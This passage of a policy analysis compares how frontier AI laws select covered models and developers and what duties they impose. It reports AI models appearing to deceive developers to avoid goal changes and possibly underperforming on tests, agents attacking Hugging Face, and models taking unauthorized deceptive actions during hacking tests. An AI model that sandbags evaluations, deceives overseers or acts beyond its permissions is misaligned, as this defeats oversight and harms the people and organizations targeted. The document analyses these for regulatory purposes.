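Hooker made many of these arguments in July 2024, and concluded that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds were likely to fail. Hooker cited evidence that the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters had roughly doubled their scores on a public leaderboard in two years, from about 39 to 77 percent, and that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, with 176 billion.

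Hooker's central argument has held up well. Before the first reasoning models were released, Hooker identified distillation, better data and extra computation at the time of use as ways to gain ability without much training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats these as the main structural threats to compute thresholds. McCandlish's disclosure is stronger evidence than anything in Hooker's essay because it concerns frontier models, whereas Hooker's examples were mostly small open models that had overtaken larger but outdated ones.

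Other parts of Hooker's argument hold up less well. Hooker compares models by parameter count, but a small model trained on a lot of data may use more compute than a larger one. Hooker also complained that no deployed model met the American threshold, which made it look like a precaution against systems that didn't exist. Several models now appear to exceed it. Hooker's objection that governments hadn't defined how to count operations still applies to California, but it applies much less to the EU since the Commission issued its guidelines.

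Hooker proposed combining a threshold that adjusts automatically to each year's models with an index of several risk measures. As the largest training runs grew, the threshold would rise and miss more of the efficient models that worried Hooker, so regulators would have to use the index to identify them.

### How many misses a filter can survive

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only has to be an easy way to find most of the models that might be dangerous, because closer examination can correct its mistakes. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

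Testers can clear a harmless model that crosses the compute threshold, though this will take more work as the number of such models grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. But testers never see a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, so the case for using one depends mainly on how often dangerous models fall below it.

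The previous section's hypothetical correlation of 0.5 between compute and risk gives a rough idea of how well a compute threshold would work. If both follow a bell curve, a law covering the tenth of models with the most compute would catch only about a third of the most dangerous tenth. To catch 80 percent of that most dangerous tenth, the law would have to cover about 45 percent of all models, which would make it expensive and a weak filter. The true correlation could be higher across all models, but it is probably lower among models close to the threshold.

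A filter can catch most dangerous models and still miss too many if each miss does enough harm. Exempting a model saves the cost of examining it but allows any harm the examination would have prevented. Suppose an examination costs $2 million and, when a model is dangerous, reduces the chance of a $1 billion disaster by ten percentage points. Examining a dangerous model then prevents an expected loss of $100 million, or 50 times the cost, so exemption is a mistake if more than one in 50 exempted models, or 2 percent, is dangerous. If the rule requires only a $50,000 report that prevents a tenth as much harm, the limit falls to 0.5 percent.

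That percentage should apply to the models just below the threshold rather than to all exempted models, because thousands of tiny, harmless ones would make almost any filter look accurate. Between 10^25 and 10^26, the exempted models now probably include some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier. An error rate above 2 percent is plausible in that range, although nobody has measured it. Governments could measure it by testing a sample of those models for the abilities their laws describe. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) avoids relying on the rate by treating compute as "a floor, not a ceiling". A model can enter a stricter category because its compute total is high or because tests show that it is dangerous despite a low total.

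## Alternatives to compute: the size of the developer and tests of capability

A law can also select developers by their size, measured in revenue or spending, or models by their results on tests of dangerous abilities. An accountant can measure a company's size without knowing anything about AI, but a size test treats all the company's models alike. A capability test measures the danger more directly, but someone has to run it before anyone knows whether the law applies. US state legislators have added size tests to compute thresholds, while the Trump administration relies on a capability test that it keeps secret.

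### SB 53's revenue test

California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules only to "large" frontier developers. A developer is large if its annual revenue is more than $500 million, according to a summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. The revenue counted is from the previous calendar year and includes that of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. The Illinois law and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House, use the same definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

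The revenue test only lightens the duties of companies that cross the compute threshold and have modest sales. It never brings a company under the law, so a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no duties unless it crosses the threshold.

A revenue test works poorly in this industry, though it is a sensible way to spare companies that can't afford a compliance department. At the rental price and utilization used in earlier sections, 10^26 operations cost about $125 million. A company in the lighter group has spent roughly that much on one training run while earning no more than $500 million a year. Most such companies would be start-ups with wealthy investors. One that had raised $4 billion and sold nothing would escape the strictest rules, though it could easily afford to comply. The test also takes time to register growth. If a company's sales went from nothing to $3 billion during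 2027, it would stay in the lighter group until January 2028.

### Minimum training costs

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act combined the compute threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that SB 1047's drafters added the minimum to answer a common criticism that the bill would cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper.

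At the same rental price, $100 million buys about 8 × 10^25 operations, so a model that crosses the compute threshold today also exceeds the minimum cost. But if the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the minimum cost becomes the harder condition to meet after about eight months. It then works like a compute threshold that rises as prices fall. After seven years, $100 million would buy about 8 × 10^26 operations, and a model trained with less would be exempt.

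A spending minimum fixed at $100 million would protect small developers permanently, but it would also exempt increasingly capable models each year, because better algorithms keep lowering the cost of a given ability.

Costs are also harder to count than operations, because companies pay different prices for the same chips. SB 1047 tried to solve this by valuing computing at average cloud prices when training began. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for such rules. They are meant to make the rules harder to game, keep the method consistent between jurisdictions and avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks. For example, if safety tests counted toward the $100 million threshold, a company that had spent $95 million would have a reason to skip $10 million of testing.

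### Regulating companies instead of models

In a proposal for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company rather than the model. A frontier law might apply to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing, exceeds a set amount. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers this way, since those companies' risky products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US firms produce frontier systems.

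Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and programming. They think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A company-based law would cover OpenAI regardless of the model's size.

A company-based law also avoids some awkward questions about counting compute. If a model keeps learning after its release, a legislature has to decide whether all the compute used to run it counts as training. If a covered model helps its developer invent a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, someone has to decide whether the new model is covered too. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with almost identical thresholds could answer such questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

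Some dangers don't come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems or a thief stealing a better training method. Brundage adds in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* that a model's behavior depends partly on its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives it, and that even a focus on whole systems is often too narrow.

Spending is also hard to measure. "Frontier AI research" isn't a standard line in a company's accounts, and the same chips may serve customers by day and run experiments at night. Gifts and discounts make measurement harder still. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three senior colleagues were leaving to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. Alphabet, Google's parent, is providing it with computing resources for at least the first year, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook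 private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). If a start-up like this trained a powerful model, its revenue might be close to zero, and its recorded spending might greatly understate the computing it had used.

Legislators therefore face a trade-off in choosing how to measure a developer's size. Auditors can check revenue easily, but a company can earn billions from businesses unrelated to AI, such as groceries. Research spending is a better sign of who is near the frontier, but a company has more freedom in deciding what to count as research.

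### SB 27's combined test

California State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). The bill would limit how the largest developers use computing for AI research. It targets the five fastest-moving labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

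The limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The $1 billion includes spending on computing and staff pay. This description comes from *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

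Whether a company is covered depends almost entirely on the spending condition. At the same rental price, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $12.5 million, or one-eightieth of $1 billion, so a company that meets the spending condition through its work on large language models will almost always meet the compute condition too. The compute condition mainly excludes companies that spend heavily on research but never train a large general model.

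Lifland and colleagues are supporters, but they worry that companies could easily avoid meeting the definition, because only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts toward the $1 billion. If a company spends $1.6 billion on AI research but assigns $700 million of it to projects with smaller models, only $900 million counts and the bill doesn't cover the company. The company would lose little by doing this if smaller models were nearly as useful for research, and better algorithms are making them more useful. Lifland and colleagues also fear that start-ups could do research with a large developer's models and pass the results back, with each start-up spending far less than $1 billion.

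### The size tests applied to three developers

Three invented developers show how the tests differ:

- A bank earns $40 billion a year and spends $400 million on AI. Using outdated methods, it trains a weak general model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $188 million.
- A laboratory with 60 employees earns $20 million and spends $100 million. It trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, for about $63 million, and the model is as good as any at breaking into computer networks.
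- A software company earns $150 million and spends $600 million on AI research. It trains a strong model with 2 × 10^26 operations, for about $250 million, and gives the weights away.

| Coverage rule | Bank with a weak model | Small laboratory with a strong model | Free open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: 10^26 operations, with stricter rules above $500 million in revenue | Covered, with the strictest rules | Not covered | Covered, with lighter rules |
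| SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act: 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 27: $1 billion in yearly research spending and one model above 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 53 places the heaviest duties on the bank, even though its model is the least dangerous. None of these rules places any duties on the laboratory, which has one of the most dangerous models. Adding a size test can't fix this, because each rule applies its full duties only to developers that meet both the size and compute conditions, so the extra test can only remove developers from coverage. To reach the laboratory, a legislature would have to cover developers that meet either a size test or a lower compute threshold.

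Ball and Ramakrishnan's general proposal sets no spending threshold, so which companies it covers depends on the figure a legislature chooses. A threshold of $300 million a year would cover the bank and the software company. Only a threshold below $100 million would cover the laboratory, and it would also cover many harmless businesses. Supporters can reply that the laboratory is a rare case because frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. That reply was strong when only the largest training runs produced frontier models, but better algorithms are weakening it.

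SB 27's failure to cover any of the three is easier to defend, because the bill is meant to slow research at the companies moving fastest, and none of the three is among them. But the bill would be a poor way to find every model that could attack a hospital.

For the open-weight model, timing matters more than the developer's size. Before release, the software company can test the model and decide not to publish it. After release, someone with a few thousand dollars can remove the model's refusals, and no test based on developer size would cover that person.

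### Executive Order 14409 and the classified benchmark

President Trump's June 2026 order uses models' cyber capabilities, rather than compute or developer size, to decide which models are covered. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.

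Under a voluntary arrangement, developers can then ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and help choose those partners.

Judging only by the order's text, this rule handles the hypothetical cases better than the size tests do. The bank's weak model would fall outside it, and the small laboratory's model should qualify however little it cost. But the benchmark measures only hacking, whereas Executive Order 14110 also named weapons and loss of control. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not qualify if it was bad at breaking into computers. The Congressional Research Service points out that narrow criteria or a major developer's refusal to participate could leave gaps.

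### What followed the August deadline

The order gave officials until August 1 to set up the benchmark and the voluntary framework. On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete but wouldn't disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so the administration chose to keep the framework private.

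Companies reviewed the framework at the White House the next day. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. According to Nolan, the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to people briefed on the meetings, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and it is unclear how these conditions relate to the NSA director's threshold. Officials may use the classified benchmark to measure national security risk. If so, a model could score high enough and still be exempt because it was open or no longer state-of-the-art.

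Excluding open models is inconsistent with a capability test, since two models with identical hacking skills can be treated differently because of how their developers distribute them. It is also odd for a review before release, because a company can withdraw a closed model if officials find a problem later, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The framework probably excludes open models because it depends on cooperation. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source as saying that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that". But this doesn't explain why American developers of open models should be left out.

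Those developers are unsure whether exclusion helps them. Nolan reports that it could mean fewer regulatory obstacles for companies trying to catch up, but could also push customers toward closed models that appear to have government approval. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. By early September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether participants could share models with foreign governments.

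### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

The government acted against one developer on the basis of capability before it had a benchmark. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking ability. On June 12, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 and the measure as a ban on its use by foreigners. In practice, the controls removed both models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable.

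Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Reports emerged on July 8 that officials had approved a wide release.

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law and calls them a "stark contradiction" of the executive order. Section 3 rejects mandatory licensing only by saying that nothing in that section authorizes it. The Commerce Department used separate export-control powers, so the ban didn't strictly contradict the order. The argument about pressure is much stronger, because a company that has watched the government take a competitor's product off the market has good reason to volunteer.

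Officials restricted Mythos seven weeks before the deadline for the benchmark, so no threshold set under the order could have helped them decide whether the model was dangerous. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But without a published criterion, outsiders can't tell whether it was a sound security decision or a punishment for Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the administration over its work for the Defense Department.

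A review tied to release also does little about what a model might do inside the company beforehand. On July 8, the day GPT-5.6 was approved, OpenAI's agents, some running on a version of that model, began their attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran without the public product's safeguards, so the attack doesn't prove that officials misjudged that product.

### A definition maintained by a federal center

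The Center for Data Innovation would keep a capability definition but have a civilian agency write it. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with developers on testing, to base the definition on the abilities that frontier laws are meant to address. The agency would consult companies and update the definition regularly.

A definition would be a clear improvement on a secret threshold. It could cover biology as well as hacking, and experts could revise it without a new statute. If states adopted it, developers would also face one definition instead of several.

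However, the proposal would base the category on dangerous abilities while keeping it focused on a "relatively small number" of models, and these aims are compatible only while few models are dangerous. Suppose 50 models in 2029 can help a novice make a toxin. A definition based on the danger would cover all 50, but one designed to stay small might cover only the five most capable. Congress would have to decide which aim comes first, because an agency that consults the companies it regulates will hear many arguments for the smaller group.

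### Having to test a model to learn whether to test it

Any definition based on capability is also circular, because somebody must test a model to find out whether the law requires testing. This problem led legislators to choose compute instead. The White House framework gives companies commercial reasons not to find out whether a model is covered, because a covered model may face up to 30 days of review and limits on employees' access to it.

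Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A duty that begins only after a test has confirmed the danger comes too late to protect the weights during training. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testing then is more accurate because the model is nearly the same as the one customers will use, but it leaves less time to act on a bad result.

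Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that lawmakers don't yet know enough about dangerous properties to write them into a statute, and that frontier laws should help society learn about them. Their reasoning is persuasive for deception, which researchers still struggle to define and measure, but less so for hacking, since a tester can see whether a model broke into a server.

Testing can itself do harm. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards during hacking tests. The models took 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations, including sending deceptive emails. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In a separate test, a model from Meta broke into another company's systems after an outside testing firm misconfigured the test environment. A law that required full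 hacking tests for every model would create more opportunities for such incidents, so safety, as well as cost, is a reason to limit the tests to models that could plausibly pose a serious risk.

### Secret criteria

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a hacking benchmark secret. A developer that knew the exact problems could train a model to solve them, or to fail them while keeping the underlying skill. The problems might also help attackers. But one purpose of a legal definition is to let companies work out their obligations in advance, and they can't do that if the threshold is secret. A small laboratory can't know whether to contact the government, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat competitors equally.

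The NSA's double role makes this worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for funding. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The outside review would reduce errors without revealing the benchmark, but companies would still have trouble predicting the result.

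Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether officials will review them. A company could then know that it had to take the tests but not what they contained, and there is no obvious reason why national security requires more secrecy than that.

### Scores that depend on the model and its tools

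A model may have an ability despite scoring low on a capability test. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite preliminary experiments in which models appeared to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though researchers dispute how well these predict behavior in real use. A model might underperform on a test for similar reasons. Ordinary refusals can also lower its score, so testers need a version that doesn't refuse. They can then train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether the score jumps, which would suggest that it had been holding back. Neither method can prove that an ability is absent.

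Results also depend on the tools, time and number of attempts that testers allow. Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least half of 100 hacking problems, and a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each one per attempt. With one attempt per problem, it solves about 20 and is exempt. With five independent attempts, the same model solves about 67 and is covered. More time to reason or better software tools could have the same effect. A benchmark therefore has to specify these conditions, because they affect coverage as much as the passing score does.

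The fairest test would probably measure what a well-equipped attacker could achieve at a realistic cost. Testers who allow only one attempt will miss abilities that criminals can easily obtain by trying again. But if they spend $10 million on computing for each problem, they may classify a model as dangerous because of results that almost no criminal could afford to reproduce. Officials would also need to repeat the test after release, because tools improve.

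One high score can therefore justify covering a model, but a low score should justify an exemption only if the testers had full access, tried hard and used up-to-date tools.

### A low compute threshold followed by a test

A law that uses capability tests to decide which models it covers must first decide which models to test. The best way to do this is to use compute as an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and to set the threshold low. A law might require a standard test for every general model above 10^25 FLOP. Developers could calculate in advance whether a model would need the test, and exceeding the threshold would have no other serious consequence.

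Such a rule would cover the small laboratory's hacking model but not the bank's weak one. It would also cover the software company's model before release, provided the law included open weights, which the White House framework does not.

Testing in stages can keep the cost down. Suppose 100 models cross the threshold in a year, an automated screening test costs $50,000 and a full examination costs $2 million. Examining every model fully would cost $200 million. Screening all 100 and fully examining the ten with the most worrying results would cost $25 million. Staging also makes Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning that a broad compute threshold can distract regulators and burden companies far from the frontier a much weaker objection, because most companies would face only the $50,000 test. The saving depends on a screening test that rarely misses a dangerous model.

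Even a low threshold can leave out a dangerous model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding company-based regulation would help, because a law that also required the largest developers to test all their significant models would cover small models distilled from large ones. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a similar approach, in which the government would examine each covered developer from the outset and test its models. An efficient model from a small laboratory could still fall outside both the compute threshold and the company-based rule, so officials would need the power to order a test when they had other evidence of danger.

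California may move partway toward this arrangement. AB 1, another bill introduced on December 7, would lower SB 53's model threshold to 10^25 operations and place evaluators inside companies, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Evaluators with continuing access could test a model before it is finished and again when better tools appear, rather than only once before release.

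## What a covered developer must do: red-teaming, disclosure and incident reports

A developer that crosses a threshold must plan, test, publish or report, depending on the law and the developer's revenue. Only the EU requires developers to test their models. California's AB 1 would place evaluators inside AI companies, which no law in force does.

### Before and during training

Executive Order 14110 applied earliest in a model's life. A company that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training run, who would own the weights, and how it would protect the run and the weights from intruders. The order set no minimum standard for that protection, so a company with weak security could comply by describing it accurately.

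Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a signatory must complete a risk framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model, and at least two weeks before release. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10^25 FLOP, so the framework can be due six weeks after the company settles on a training plan. In the framework, the company divides each risk into tiers, describes the safeguards for each tier, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example after a set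 amount of compute.

The three state laws require much less at this stage. No developer has to announce a training run. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a framework covering the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those internal risks. A smaller frontier developer has neither duty, although thieves could do as much harm with its weights.

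The state definitions also leave a gap during training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than that. If a model deceived its developer partway through training, the company could argue that no frontier model was involved, so it had nothing to report.

### Testing and disclosure before release

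Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods and to carry out and document "adversarial testing" (red-teaming). Under the Code, a signatory identifies the model's systemic risks before release, analyzes them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Before putting the model on the market, it gives the AI Office a report on the model and the assessment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The company writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk, but it must justify them to officials who can order it to reduce the risk.

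The 2023 order required companies to report how their models performed in red-teaming based on federal guidance. Until that guidance existed, they had to share the results of any relevant red-teaming they had done, so a company that had done none had no results to share.

SB 53 doesn't mention red-teaming. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. The text in AGORA lists seven items: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A company could provide all seven without testing the model for anything dangerous. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

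SB 53 indirectly requires large developers to test their models. Each must write a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, and then comply with it. A company that promises 500 hours of red-teaming on biological weapons before each release but stops after 200 has broken the law, while a competitor that promises 100 hours and completes them has complied. Cautious companies therefore have a reason to promise little, although critics can read a framework and point out that it is weak.

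AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a legislature can require testing without fixing the method in law. The EU requires state-of-the-art methods without naming them, which avoids the problem with requiring 500 hours of a particular test that might be pointless two years later.

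New York and Illinois copied most of California's disclosure rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including reporting requirements. These differences would make it harder for a company to keep its framework vague in New York.

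Illinois made the largest addition by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. This is the first such requirement in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor can read unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the company. But the audit concerns compliance with the framework and disclosure rules, so a company with a dangerous model and a modest framework could pass. A separate bill in the New York State Senate would have outsiders verify that large developers follow their own frameworks, and it has the same limitation.

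None of the three states prohibits a company from releasing a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, unless the company's framework rules out the release.

### Incident reports after release

The duty to report incidents also applies to a model that the developer uses only internally. The deadlines differ more than the other state rules do:

| Law | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
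| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts for a reasonable belief, that one occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the company has facts for a reasonable belief that one occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
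| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after the company discovers the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
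| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

The date the reporting period starts can matter as much as its length. Suppose a company loses control of a model and someone is hurt. On March 4 its engineers have good reason to believe the model was responsible, and on March 20 they finish their investigation. In New York and Illinois the report is due on March 7. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on March 20, which would move the deadline to April 4.

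The 24-hour rule is weaker than it sounds because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. If an agent escapes and is about to shut down a hospital's ventilators, the escape isn't an incident until someone is injured, unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. In most cases, then, the rule requires a developer to warn the police about further injuries only after someone has already been hurt.

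The EU uses a different term, "serious incident". Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines it as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, so the threshold is far lower than California's, which is more than 50 casualties, but a near miss doesn't count.

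Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines in days. The Code also covers cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident omits. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* puts the deadline for reporting a serious breach at five days. A signatory would have trouble arguing that an attack like the one on Hugging Face didn't qualify, though it is unclear whether unreleased models are covered.

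Providers know their reporting deadlines to the day, but they still have to work out which events are serious enough to report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting among the questions the Code leaves open. In September 2025, the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes reports under Article 55.

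Both systems try to make companies less afraid to report incidents. The states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Under the Code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, though according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. The Code also requires companies to collect relevant information before an incident, because logs are easily lost or overwritten. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies must keep incident reports for at least five years and other safety records for at least ten.

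### One company at each threshold

Suppose a start-up called Plover sells its models in the EU and all three states, and the laws stay as they are. It already keeps the technical documentation that the European Commission requires for every general-purpose model. Its other duties arrive in stages:

| Date | Change at Plover | Duties in the EU | Duties in the three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Plans Plover 1 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, after earning $80 million in 2026 | Notification, risk framework, testing, safeguards, report to the AI Office, cybersecurity, incident reports | None |
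| February 2028 | Starts training Plover 2 with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, after earning $300 million in 2027 | The same duties for a second model | Incident reports; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protections in California and Illinois |
| September 2028 | Releases Plover 2 | Full assessment and report before release, monitoring afterward | Transparency report with the seven basic items |
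| January 2029 | Counts as large, after earning $700 million in 2028 | No change | Published framework; internal-risk summaries; disclosure statements and fees in New York and Illinois; yearly audit in Illinois from April |

Plover takes on almost all its European duties in 2027, when it is small and its model is well below the American threshold. Its heaviest duties under US state law begin on a January 1, without any change to its models.

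Plover's state duties in 2028 also lack a penalty, because all three laws penalize only large developers for missing reports and false statements. If Plover concealed an incident that year, California's attorney general would have to rely on another statute, perhaps the Unfair Competition Law used against OpenAI.

Once Plover is large, it can't develop or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement. The statement names Plover's contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. Filing 60 days late could cost $60,000 in each state. The maximum penalty for more serious violations is $1 million in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide sales, which would be $21 million for Plover.

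Plover doesn't have to produce a risk summary for Plover 2 just because it has become a large developer. Large developers must produce one when they release or substantially modify a model, and Plover was still small when it released Plover 2 in September 2028. It could keep selling the model for years without a summary, although its new framework has to cover the model.

### The weight of a duty and the breadth of the filter

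A rule can cover developers broadly if its duties are cheap, because a harmless company covered by mistake loses little, but expensive duties require more precise coverage. Suppose a threshold covers 60 developers and ten of them have dangerous models. The other 50 together waste $2.5 million a year if the duty costs each of them $50,000, and $250 million if it costs $5 million.

The lightest duty would cost each company roughly $50,000 a year, based on the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate of about 333 hours of paperwork, at $150 an hour. That is 0.04 percent of the $125 million that a training run of 10^26 operations costs at the rental price used earlier, and 0.4 percent of the cost of a run of 10^25 operations. Cost was therefore a poor reason to keep the reporting threshold as high as 10^26.

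The same is true of SB 53's basic duties. An analysis for the California Legislature called the bill's approach "very light-touch", and a transparency report with seven items is probably cheaper than the federal paperwork. California could require this report from many more developers at little cost, though it would learn little about danger from one so short.

The revenue test limits the heavier state duties to companies that can afford them, but it doesn't help identify dangerous models. A rich company with a harmless model still has to pay for a framework, and in Illinois for an audit. Latham & Watkins expect companies that already comply in California and New York to need only "modest adjustments" for Illinois, with no significant new spending for more than a year. That is plausible because the laws' texts are so similar, but the estimate covers only the added cost of a third law, and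 the firm gives no dollar figure. The audit could be expensive at first, since few firms have AI safety expertise, auditing experience and independence.

Of the laws in force, the EU's has the heaviest duties and the broadest coverage, when heavier duties should come with narrower coverage. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about five to 15 providers would be subject to it. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Duties written for a few of the richest laboratories may therefore fall on many ordinary developers.

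Two features of the EU system reduce the mismatch. A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the Code allows simpler compliance for smaller companies and less scrutiny where the risk is lower. Both depend on officials who have time to examine individual cases. The drafters recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

### Compliance in 2026

At the August 10 hearing on the Hugging Face attack, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Her remark shows that seven months after the law took effect, the chair of the committee that oversees the subject couldn't tell whether companies were complying. It isn't evidence that they were breaking the law.

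The design of SB 53 explains much of this uncertainty. Anyone can check whether a large developer has published a framework, but not whether its staff follow it. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details. They send incident reports and internal-risk summaries through a confidential portal run by Cal OES. The office's annual incident summaries, due to begin in January 2027, will be anonymized.

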